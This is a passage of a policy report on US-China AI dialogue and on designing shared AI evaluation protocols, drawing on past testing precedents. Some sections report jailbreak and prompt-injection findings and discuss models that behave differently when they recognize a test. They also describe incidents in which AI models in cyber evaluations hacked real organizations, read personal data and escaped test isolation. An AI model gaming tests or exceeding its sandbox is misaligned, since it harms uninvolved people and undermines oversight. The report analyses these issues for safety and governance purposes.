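| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Incident channel | Yes | Yes |
| Next round | By November | In November |
| Testing models before release | On the expected agenda, according to Bessent | Not in the public summary |

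The White House said that Trump and Xi had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). Chinese officials kept the older term. In November, a Chinese account of the leaders' remarks still used "artificial intelligence" when paraphrasing Xi, but used "super intelligence" when paraphrasing Trump (reproduced in Xiong, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026).

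The choice of term would matter if the talks ever got as far as designing a test. A protocol for "super intelligence" would need a rule for which models count, such as a minimum amount of computing used to train them, and a high minimum would exempt most chatbots. A protocol for "AI" could cover systems as simple as a face-recognition camera. Neither government has published a definition, so for now the difference may be only in wording.

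### What happened in November

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides "to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models" before release (ChinaTechNews.com, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The same day, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said there had been conversations "at a technical level" but that there was nothing to announce (Prokerala, *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio*, 2026).

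Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. In the Chinese account, Xi called for coordination against AI security risks and for keeping AI under human control. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the leaders had agreed humans should be involved in any military decision AI makes, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither account mentions testing.

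The leaders discussed AI, but there is no public sign that a separate round of talks took place in November or that officials compared evaluation methods. Officials may have done so privately, since Rubio's remark suggests that some earlier exchanges were not announced. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

An incident channel lets one government tell the other that a model has already done something dangerous. An evaluation is meant to find out beforehand whether it could, so the channel is not an evaluation standard. EconoTimes found nothing in the public documents about who would staff the AI channel, which incidents would count or what either side should do after an alert.

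The channel could still help with later work on tests, because the two governments would have to agree on what counts as a serious incident. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that the channel requires only an acknowledgement of shared vulnerabilities, not strategic trust. That is probably why the governments could agree on it first. But earlier direct lines between the two countries have a poor record. After American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts.

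### Who is in the room

The United States sent technical experts to its first official AI talks with China, held in Geneva in May 2024, and China sent political and foreign-policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that China saw the talks partly as a way to stabilize the wider relationship, while the United States concentrated on national security and managing risk.

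By 2026 economic officials were leading the contacts on both sides, which reduced the mismatch, but their ministries do not test AI models. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that leaders need agencies that can evaluate models and define thresholds. Without such agencies, it warns, an endorsement from the top produces "a channel rather than a process", which fairly describes the position in December.

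Companies are also missing from the talks, as the researcher Manoj Harjani pointed out to Lim and Kok. Their absence matters more for AI than it did for nuclear tests, because private companies own the most advanced models and know the most about them.

### What the two governments want

The United States wants to stay ahead of China in AI. *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (Gonzalez, 2026) reports that Bessent said in September that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race. *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Trump, in Shenzhen, opposed global rules that could constrain AI. But the administration also worries about Chinese models, which Bessent called "dangerous" and said attackers were using in cyberattacks. Exchanging warnings and testing practices suits these aims because Washington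 could learn something about Chinese models without slowing American companies.

China wants to catch up, and Lim and Kok report that it has objected to measures that could stop it. On the Monday before the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Beijing would have reason to suspect that the United States might use a test for dangerous capabilities to justify more such controls.

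Xi has urged safeguards more openly than Trump, but his public appeals don't specify any test, limit or inspector, so they are weak evidence of what China would accept in a protocol. More concretely, two Chinese ministries have proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies, citing the risk that AI could escape control or spread improperly, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). These controls would also keep Chinese technology in China.

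China also formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July 2026, mainly in the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026). If those countries adopted Chinese tests, China would have the first-mover advantage that Mattli and Büthe describe, and American companies might have to pass Chinese tests to sell there.

### The bodies that write the methods

Six bodies or groups of bodies do most of the formal work on AI evaluation:

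| Body | Relevant work | Who is missing |
|---|---|---|
| International network of AI safety and security institutes | Joint tests of advanced models | China, and most developing countries |
| ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 | International standards on AI terms, management and testing | Taiwan; safety institutes take part only through national delegations |
| ITU | Standards for AI in networks and other applications | Taiwan |
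| CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 | European standards supporting the EU's AI Act | The United States and China have no vote |
| CAISI | American evaluations and guidance | Foreign governments have no vote |
| China's standards committees and safety institutions | Chinese rules for chatbots and tests of advanced models | Foreign governments have no vote |

The institutes' network began in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name left out "safety", which the British and American institutes had already dropped from their own names that year.

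In the network's first joint test, the American, British and Singaporean institutes all evaluated Llama 3.1 405B, a model from the American company Meta. They found that small differences in method could change a model's score. Members of the Common Criteria seldom compare results on identical samples in this way. Singapore later led a joint test of two models in ten languages, including French, Malay, Kiswahili and Telugu, which found safeguards somewhat weaker outside English. A third joint test checked AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer, for problems such as leaking private information.

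The choice of test languages is a mild example of national interest in a technical detail. Kenya and Singapore gain from tests in languages their people use. Including these languages also makes the tests more representative, because a safeguard that works only in English does not protect someone who writes in Kiswahili.

The United States and China both belong to SC 42, the joint AI committee of ISO and the IEC. Its best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, covers how an organization manages its AI, so a company can be certified without anyone testing whether its model can help someone make a weapon. SC 42 has also been writing a series on testing AI systems, but the committee works by consensus, and developers may release several rounds of new models before it finishes one document.

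Both countries also belong to the ITU, but the American government distrusts it. The White House's *AI Action Plan* of July 2025 listed the ITU among the bodies working on AI governance. It complained that many of these efforts promoted burdensome rules or had been influenced by Chinese companies seeking to shape standards for face recognition and surveillance. Chinese companies had indeed proposed ITU standards on face recognition. The complaint also reflects an American preference for industry-led committees, where American companies have more influence than they do in an intergovernmental agency.

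### How the EU's law shapes its tests

The EU has tied its AI standards to the AI Act, which sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applicants. If a company follows a European standard that the Commission has approved for one of these requirements, authorities presume that the company meets that requirement. JTC 21, a joint committee of two European standards organizations, writes these standards at the Commission's request.

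Europe could not adopt the international texts unchanged, partly because they define risk differently from the AI Act. ISO traditionally defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, usually an organization's own. The AI Act defines it by the probability and severity of harm, and is concerned with people's health, safety and fundamental rights. If a bank's lending software wrongly rejects one applicant in 50, the bank may treat this as a small loss of business, but a European assessor has to consider the effect on those applicants, especially if most of them belong to one ethnic group.

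This is good evidence that a legal interest shaped technical content, and the reason is documented. Serving that interest delayed Europe. The committee missed its original deadline of April 2025, and that November the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, partly because the standards were not ready.

The EU handles the most advanced general-purpose models separately, through a code of practice published in July 2025. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were among the first signatories. Meta refused to sign, and the first published list included no Chinese company.

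### What American and Chinese evaluators look for

When the US Commerce Department renamed its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, it told the centre to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The department also stated a national interest more directly than governments usually do in a testing body's mandate. It told CAISI to look for hidden backdoors in foreign models, guard against "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation of American technology and help secure American dominance of AI standards.

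China's chatbot rules start from political content. In 2024 the country's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published security requirements that became the basis for a national standard the following year. They list 31 risks, including discrimination, breaches of privacy and violations of "core socialist values", such as inciting people to overthrow the socialist system. A company must have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and put at least 1,000 of them, chosen at random, to its model. At least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable.

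A chatbot that refused to discuss anything sensitive could easily pass that test. TC260 evidently expected companies to optimize for the test and tried to prevent this by requiring two further sets of at least 500 questions each. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions in one set and no more than 5 per cent in the other, which includes questions about China's political system and history.

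But a model can meet the 90 per cent minimum and still have a serious weakness. Suppose 50 of the 2,000 questions concern terrorism. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about 25 of them, so a model that answered all of these badly and everything else well would score about 97.5 per cent. Chinese officials also run their own checks before a public chatbot can launch, and these may find problems that the company's test misses.

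American policy has political content too. The 2025 *AI Action Plan* directed CAISI to study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party positions, and an executive order issued the same day directed federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. But the American order applies only to federal purchases, while China's content rules legally bind any company that offers a chatbot to the public there.

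The two countries have more in common on catastrophic risks. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute backed by the Chinese government, published tests of American and Chinese models for deception, the ability to copy themselves, and help with cyberattacks and with biological and chemical weapons. The lab belongs to the China AI Safety and Development Association, which Chinese institutions launched in February 2025 as a counterpart to the foreign safety institutes. So China has people who could discuss these tests with CAISI, although they do not seem to have had a visible part in the official dialogue.

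### American tests of Chinese models

In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. CAISI did not need DeepSeek's permission because DeepSeek publishes its models' weights (the numbers that determine how a model responds), so anyone can download and run the models.

In CAISI's tests, one DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests that used a common jailbreak (a way of phrasing a request to get around safeguards), compared with 8 per cent for the American models. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions hidden in the material they were given. CAISI also reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models did.

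Eric Hartford, an American developer of open models, replied that the report contained no evidence of a backdoor or of a model sending data to China. That is a fair answer to anyone who took the report as proof of spying, but it does not refute the findings about jailbreaks and agents. Small choices of method are unlikely to explain a difference as large as 94 to 8.

The test of political narratives is more open to objection because CAISI measured how often models repeated misleading claims from the Chinese government, but not from any other government. A Chinese institute could write a similar test of American official claims and would probably get the opposite ranking. Even if CAISI marked every answer correctly, the result doesn't show that American models are more truthful in general. The jailbreak test is a better candidate for a shared protocol, because both governments object to a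 chatbot that explains how to build a bomb.

### The dispute over copied models

On 8 September 2026, less than two weeks before the New York talks, the National Security Agency and two other American government agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and three other Chinese companies of copying American models through distillation. In distillation, a developer asks a strong model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to reproduce the answers. Lim and Kok report that the agencies described "malicious campaigns" and said that the Chinese government was probably aware of them.

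China rejected the accusation as "groundless". Distillation is a common technique and is not illegal in itself, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models. American companies have a commercial interest in the accusation, and outsiders cannot check the companies' records of who queried their models and what they asked.

The dispute makes it harder to share access to models because an evaluator collects much the same material as someone trying to copy the model. To find out whether a model will help with a cyberattack, an evaluator asks it many difficult questions and keeps the full answers. An evaluator may also ask for a version without safeguards, or for the reasoning that the company hides from ordinary users, both of which would be especially useful to a competitor.

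Copying a model can involve far more exchanges than evaluating it, though. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek of collecting more than 150,000 exchanges with its models, and another Chinese company, MiniMax, of collecting more than 13 million. An evaluator that put 2,000 questions to a model ten times each would collect 20,000 answers, less than a seventh of the DeepSeek figure. Limiting the number of questions could reduce the risk of copying, but evaluators would still learn how a model handles the most sensitive ones.

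Access is also already unequal. American evaluators can download many of the best Chinese models, while the leading American companies keep their strongest models closed and do not offer them in China. If each country opened its models to the other's evaluators, China would gain more new access than the United States. The United States would also gain some access, because some Chinese companies keep their strongest models closed, and evaluators could see models before their release. But an American official who believes that China is already copying American models has little reason to accept that exchange.

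## Which lessons carry over to AI evaluation protocols?

If the United States and China ever negotiate a shared AI evaluation, their delegates will face problems that earlier negotiators faced over drugs, cars, telephones and bombs. Most of these problems have a known countermeasure that worked at least once. Some of these countermeasures would be harder to apply to AI because models change within months, some test questions are themselves dangerous, and a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test.

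### Splitting the difference

The ICH regions chose nine-month dog studies, halfway between the lengths they had previously required, without evidence for nine months in particular. AI negotiators could likewise choose a midpoint, without evidence for it, when they set the number of attempts a model gets at a dangerous task.

In a hypothetical negotiation, countries A and B must agree on how many times to test whether a model can break into a replica of a hospital's computer network. If the model succeeds even once, its developer must add safeguards before release. A's delegates ask for 300 attempts. B's delegates ask for 20, because each attempt costs $500 and B's companies have several models close to release. They settle on 160, the midpoint.

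If a model succeeds in a share p of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The table gives that chance for three models.

| Attempts | Succeeds 1 time in 20 | Succeeds 1 time in 100 | Succeeds 1 time in 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (B's proposal) | 64% | 18% | 4% |
| 160 (the midpoint) | Over 99.9% | 80% | 27% |
| 300 (A's proposal) | Over 99.9% | 95% | 45% |
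| 1,000 (a determined attacker) | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 86% |

The midpoint works well for the model that succeeds once in 20 attempts. But a criminal group that could make 1,000 attempts would almost certainly get into the hospital with the model that succeeds once in 100, and that model would pass the midpoint test one time in five. If both governments want to miss such a model at most one time in 20, they need 299 attempts. If they also worry about the model that succeeds once in 500 attempts, they need about 1,500, far more than either side asked for.

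The delegates could avoid this by first agreeing on the lowest success rate that matters and how often the test may fail to detect it. The formula then gives the number of attempts. The GSM group did something similar when it settled most of its criteria a year before the radio trials. Governments would still have to bargain over how much risk to accept, which is a political question.

They would also have to agree on how much effort the testers make. Suppose B accepts 300 attempts but gives its testers so little time to prepare that they get the model to succeed only once in 1,000 attempts, while a skilled attacker would get it to succeed once in 100. The chance of seeing at least one success in the test falls from 95 to 26 per cent, not much better than under B's original proposal.

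### Vague clauses and optional parts

Japan and the Western drug companies could both accept the bridging study because each interpreted it differently. Two governments might similarly accept an AI protocol that requires a developer to repeat the tests after a "significant change" to a model. One could apply that requirement only to new models, and the other to every monthly update.

Vague wording is sometimes worth accepting to reach an agreement. But Japanese practice took 25 years to loosen under the ICH guideline, and AI developers will not wait that long. Members of the Common Criteria, the IT security scheme, handled a similar problem by writing profiles with specific tests for each type of product. AI delegates could attach a list of 20 sample updates to the clause and mark which ones require a new test, which would also expose any disagreement about what the clause means.

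Similar policy language can also hide disagreement. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim et al., 2025) compared 44 American and Chinese documents and found at least moderate overlap on every major risk it tracked except privacy. That overlap is encouraging for dialogue but weak evidence that the two governments could agree on a test. For example, both countries' documents call for transparency, but some of the Chinese rules concern the algorithms that recommend content to users. The paper also relies on documents collected in April 2024, before President Trump rescinded an executive order that was important to the comparison.

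Optional parts are safer than vague clauses if the results stay separate, as they do for each phase of the worldwide car test. An AI protocol could have a common core on cyberattacks and weapons, with optional parts for local languages or political content.

A combined score would hide failures on questions about weapons, which both governments care about most. If a model gives acceptable answers to 990 of 1,000 political questions but only 60 of 100 weapons questions, its overall score is 95 per cent, although it fails 40 per cent of the weapons questions.

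### What can evaluators publish?

ETSI's experts kept a weak cipher secret, so the people who relied on it could not find out how weak it was. AI evaluators can avoid part of that mistake by publishing the scoring rules, the number of attempts, how long the testers prepared and what limits they worked under.

AI evaluators cannot safely publish every test question. A good set of questions about making a pathogen could help somebody make one, and developers can train a model on any test they have seen. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) adds that a precise measure of a dangerous ability could guide a government trying to build that ability.

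The GSM radio trials relied on scrutiny by competitors instead of publication. Rival evaluators could likewise inspect each other's procedures on harmless questions while keeping the dangerous ones secret. Each side would know how the other tests but would have to take the secret questions on trust. Bucknall and colleagues point to early demonstrations of secure test environments that keep the test data private, which might eventually reduce the need for trust.

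### Adopting a test before it works

The ICH adopted tests in genetically engineered mice before anyone had shown that they reliably detected human carcinogens. Governments in a hurry could make the same mistake with AI tests. A written biology quiz is quick and cheap, but a high score may not show how much a model would help a person in a laboratory.

The ICH handled the evidence better when it later tested whether companies could skip some rat studies, because it checked predictions of the results against completed studies. AI evaluators could likewise use the quiz to predict the outcome of a slower trial with human volunteers, and keep running the trials until the predictions had proved accurate. They would need many models known to give dangerous help, far more than the six human carcinogens in the mouse programme.

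Time is a bigger obstacle for AI than for drugs. A carcinogen is the same chemical after ten years, so regulators can judge a new test against old results. An AI model may be obsolete before a year-long volunteer trial ends, and a quiz that worked for that model may not work for its successor.

### Models that recognize a test

An AI developer could deliberately make a model behave differently during tests, as Volkswagen did to its cars with a defeat device. A developer could also train a model on questions much like those in the test without meaning to cheat. A model may also behave better when it detects signs of a test, even if nobody designed it to. An inspector could in principle find a defeat device by reading the car's software, but a language model has no equivalent line of code.

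Evaluators can check whether a model was trained on the test by holding back some questions. A model that does much better on the published questions than on comparable unseen ones was probably trained on the published ones. This comparison does not help if the model recognizes both sets as tests.

For that problem, the best precedent is the portable equipment that exposed Volkswagen by measuring its cars' emissions on ordinary roads. AI companies could compare a model's behaviour in tests with samples of its behaviour in real use. If it complies with 1 per cent of dangerous requests in the test and 10 per cent in use, the test understates the rate by a factor of ten, just as official figures understated diesel emissions. A government is unlikely to give a rival government its companies' user records, but it could report the size of the gap.

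### Tests that reached real systems

A realistic test of an AI system's hacking ability can harm uninvolved people, whereas an on-road emissions test only adds one more car to the traffic.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which the company's Claude models got into the computers of real organizations. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. In the fourth case, from January 2026, the model accidentally cut off its intended target and tried to stop. Muncaster's *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (2026) reports that a second misconfiguration blocked the command it used to stop, and that the model tried to give up seven more times. The model then found an outside organization's machine, mistook it for part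 of the exercise, gained control of it and read someone's personal information.

Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed this case. The company later widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. One evaluation partner had built all four tests, so better contractors might have prevented these cases.

Better contractors would not remove the risk entirely. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also describes a British government test in which Claude Mythos 5, which had internet access by design,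 took unauthorized actions online.

In a joint test, a similar accident could put an American model inside a Chinese hospital's network, and China might reasonably suspect an attack. The protocol should therefore specify who checks the isolation, who can stop a test, who keeps the records and whom to call if something goes wrong. Muncaster quotes OpenAI as saying that AI developers have no clear standard for reporting misbehaviour during training and testing. The two countries could write one through the US–China incident channel.

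### Models change faster than committees

METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model can complete half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that these time horizons, measured mostly on software tasks, are doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks.

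At that rate, the length of task models can handle grows tenfold in a year. ISO and the IEC typically revise a standard every five years, according to *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024).

Longer tasks also make measurement more labor-intensive. Timing three people on each of 100 tasks that take 27 hours would take 8,100 hours, or about four years of full-time work, and that total doubles each time the tasks double in length. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), METR has therefore often estimated human times for the longest tasks instead of measuring them.

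Cotra, who works at METR, reports that one model released in early 2026 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because the model could already do most of the tasks then in use. If a treaty had set a limit of 24 hours, nobody could have said with confidence whether the model was within it.

Some abilities are hard to score. In November METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). So evaluators cannot yet rely on models to make up for a shortage of good tests.

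A protocol could address some of this by setting a fixed method for choosing tasks and letting a technical group replace the tasks every few months. Replacement should be automatic unless both governments object, because companies may lobby for a delay, as European carmakers did over plug-in hybrids. Test results could also expire after, say, six months, so that an old pass would not count for an updated model.

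### Trusting the other side's testers

American officials overestimated the yields of Soviet nuclear tests when they applied a formula based on tests in Nevada without the right correction. AI evaluators in two countries could make a similar error if they measured human performance differently.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous re-analysis of METR's data, examines errors in the human completion times. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move a model's time horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A model with a measured horizon of 20 hours might be measured at 9 hours in one country and 46 in another. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, so the two countries would probably still agree on how fast models were improving.

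In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union measured the same nuclear explosions, each with its own instruments. Joint measurement is easier with AI, since evaluators in the United States and China can download the same open model and run the same test on it. If their results differ, they can compare procedures to find out why. The international network of AI safety institutes has already run a joint test of this kind, though without China.

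Testing the same open model would show whether the two countries get the same result when neither has a reason to cheat. Matching results would not prove that either country tests its own closed models honestly, and such tests would not stop leaks, which were one of the American objections to Chinese phone laboratories.

### Where could rivals start?

*Time to Act* (Wallin and Reddie, 2023), an early proposal, argues that governments can share methods for checking AI systems without sharing the methods that make the systems powerful. It cites the exchange of geological data under the Threshold Test Ban Treaty as a precedent and suggests ISO and the IEC's joint AI committee as a venue.

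Bucknall and colleagues are more cautious about that separation. Evaluators try to find out the most a model can do, and some of their techniques also make it more capable in ordinary use. For instance, asking a model to reason step by step greatly improved its results on many tasks, and some developers later built this instruction into their products. A country that shared its best evaluation techniques might therefore help its rival catch up.

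"In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?" compares four areas of joint work and judges that rivals could cooperate more easily on verification and shared protocols than on evaluations or shared infrastructure. Verification means confirming a specific claim, such as how much computing power a developer used to train a model. The Open Skies Treaty similarly allowed aircraft flying over another country to carry only certified sensors of an agreed resolution. An evaluation is more open-ended and may reveal things that even the developer did not know. Joint tests may also require access to models and equipment, which a rival could tamper with.

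This ranking is persuasive about leaks but is a weaker guide to how hard the bargaining would be. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a limit of 150 kilotons in 1974 but did not settle how to verify it until 1990. Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge that states use standards to advance their own interests and that protocols can become politicized.

They also suggest that rivals could avoid secrets by evaluating whether models produce false or biased content. That may be a poor place for the United States and China to start, because their governments would disagree about many of the correct answers. It would probably be easier to test whether an AI agent follows malicious instructions hidden in an email, since neither government wants its own AI agents to do that.

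*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* proposes that like-minded countries set safety thresholds, because a threshold reflects how much risk a society accepts. It assigns incident response plans to a group that includes the United States and China. The September 2026 agreement on an incident channel fits this division, although it came from leaders and economic officials rather than safety institutes.

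Specialists made similar suggestions at a Brookings event in October 2026, according to *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment proposed technical exchanges on the risk of losing control of AI and on models that recognize when they are being tested. Kyle Chan of Brookings favoured "selective sharing", starting with limited information about incidents. James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, rejected arms control as a framework for now because the two countries see the risks differently and lack the necessary data.

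### Evaluators inside the company

A possible model for access appeared in October 2026, when Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started giving a METR team access similar to that of its employees. Six METR staff received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require some redactions but cannot veto METR's conclusions, as Boero (2026) explains in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*.

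There is already some evidence that outside scrutiny helps. Anthropic found the transcripts that its first search had missed, including the fourth hacking incident, while collecting material for METR in August.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) showed the limits a few weeks after the October announcement. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other AI developers. METR was free to disclose the redactions and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. ETSI never gave users that much information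 about its weak ciphers, but readers still can't check much of METR's argument for themselves.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR is too small and too close to the company, and Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but supervisors have legal powers that METR lacks. These are strong objections to treating METR as a regulator, but its findings still have value, especially when it discloses what it had to leave out.

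The arrangement would be much harder to extend to a rival. METR lists American companies and American, British and European public bodies among its partners, so Beijing would have little reason to trust it. A Chinese evaluator at Anthropic would come from the country the company most wants to keep its information from. Even allies cannot count on access. Muncaster cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from Britain's AI Security Institute before the model's release.

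A more realistic version would follow the OECD's chemical safety system. Each government would give domestic evaluators a legal right of access to its own companies' models. Foreign inspectors would check how well those evaluators worked, without having access to the models themselves. The OECD system's redaction rules could carry over almost unchanged, since each side would benefit from knowing what the other had withheld. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face told TechCrunch that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes. Foreign inspectors could check both without seeing a company's secrets.

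### Is a weak joint test worse than none?

A weak test can do harm because people rely on it. A developer could advertise that its model had passed an evaluation approved by the US and China, and a smaller country might drop its own stricter test. Weak standards are also hard to withdraw, as the A5/2 cipher and Europe's old emissions test showed. If either country learned from the talks how to get more capability out of its models, both countries could end up less safe than they would be with no test.

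One argument for running even a poor test is that it gives officials and scientists a reason to work together, as the Joint Verification Experiment did in 1988. Chan similarly thinks that official approval from the top matters in China, even if the first talks achieve little.

Contact alone has had mixed results, however. The American and Soviet seismologists who met in 1959 had too little data to settle their disagreements, but in 1988 each side obtained its own measurements.

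The two governments could get much of that benefit without issuing a joint certificate. They could run the same procedure on the same open model, exchange the results and each set their own limit, as the United States and Europe do for phone radiation. A flaw in the test would then be less dangerous, because nobody could present the result as proof that a model was safe. The flaw would also be easier to correct, because no company's right to sell a product would depend on the test.
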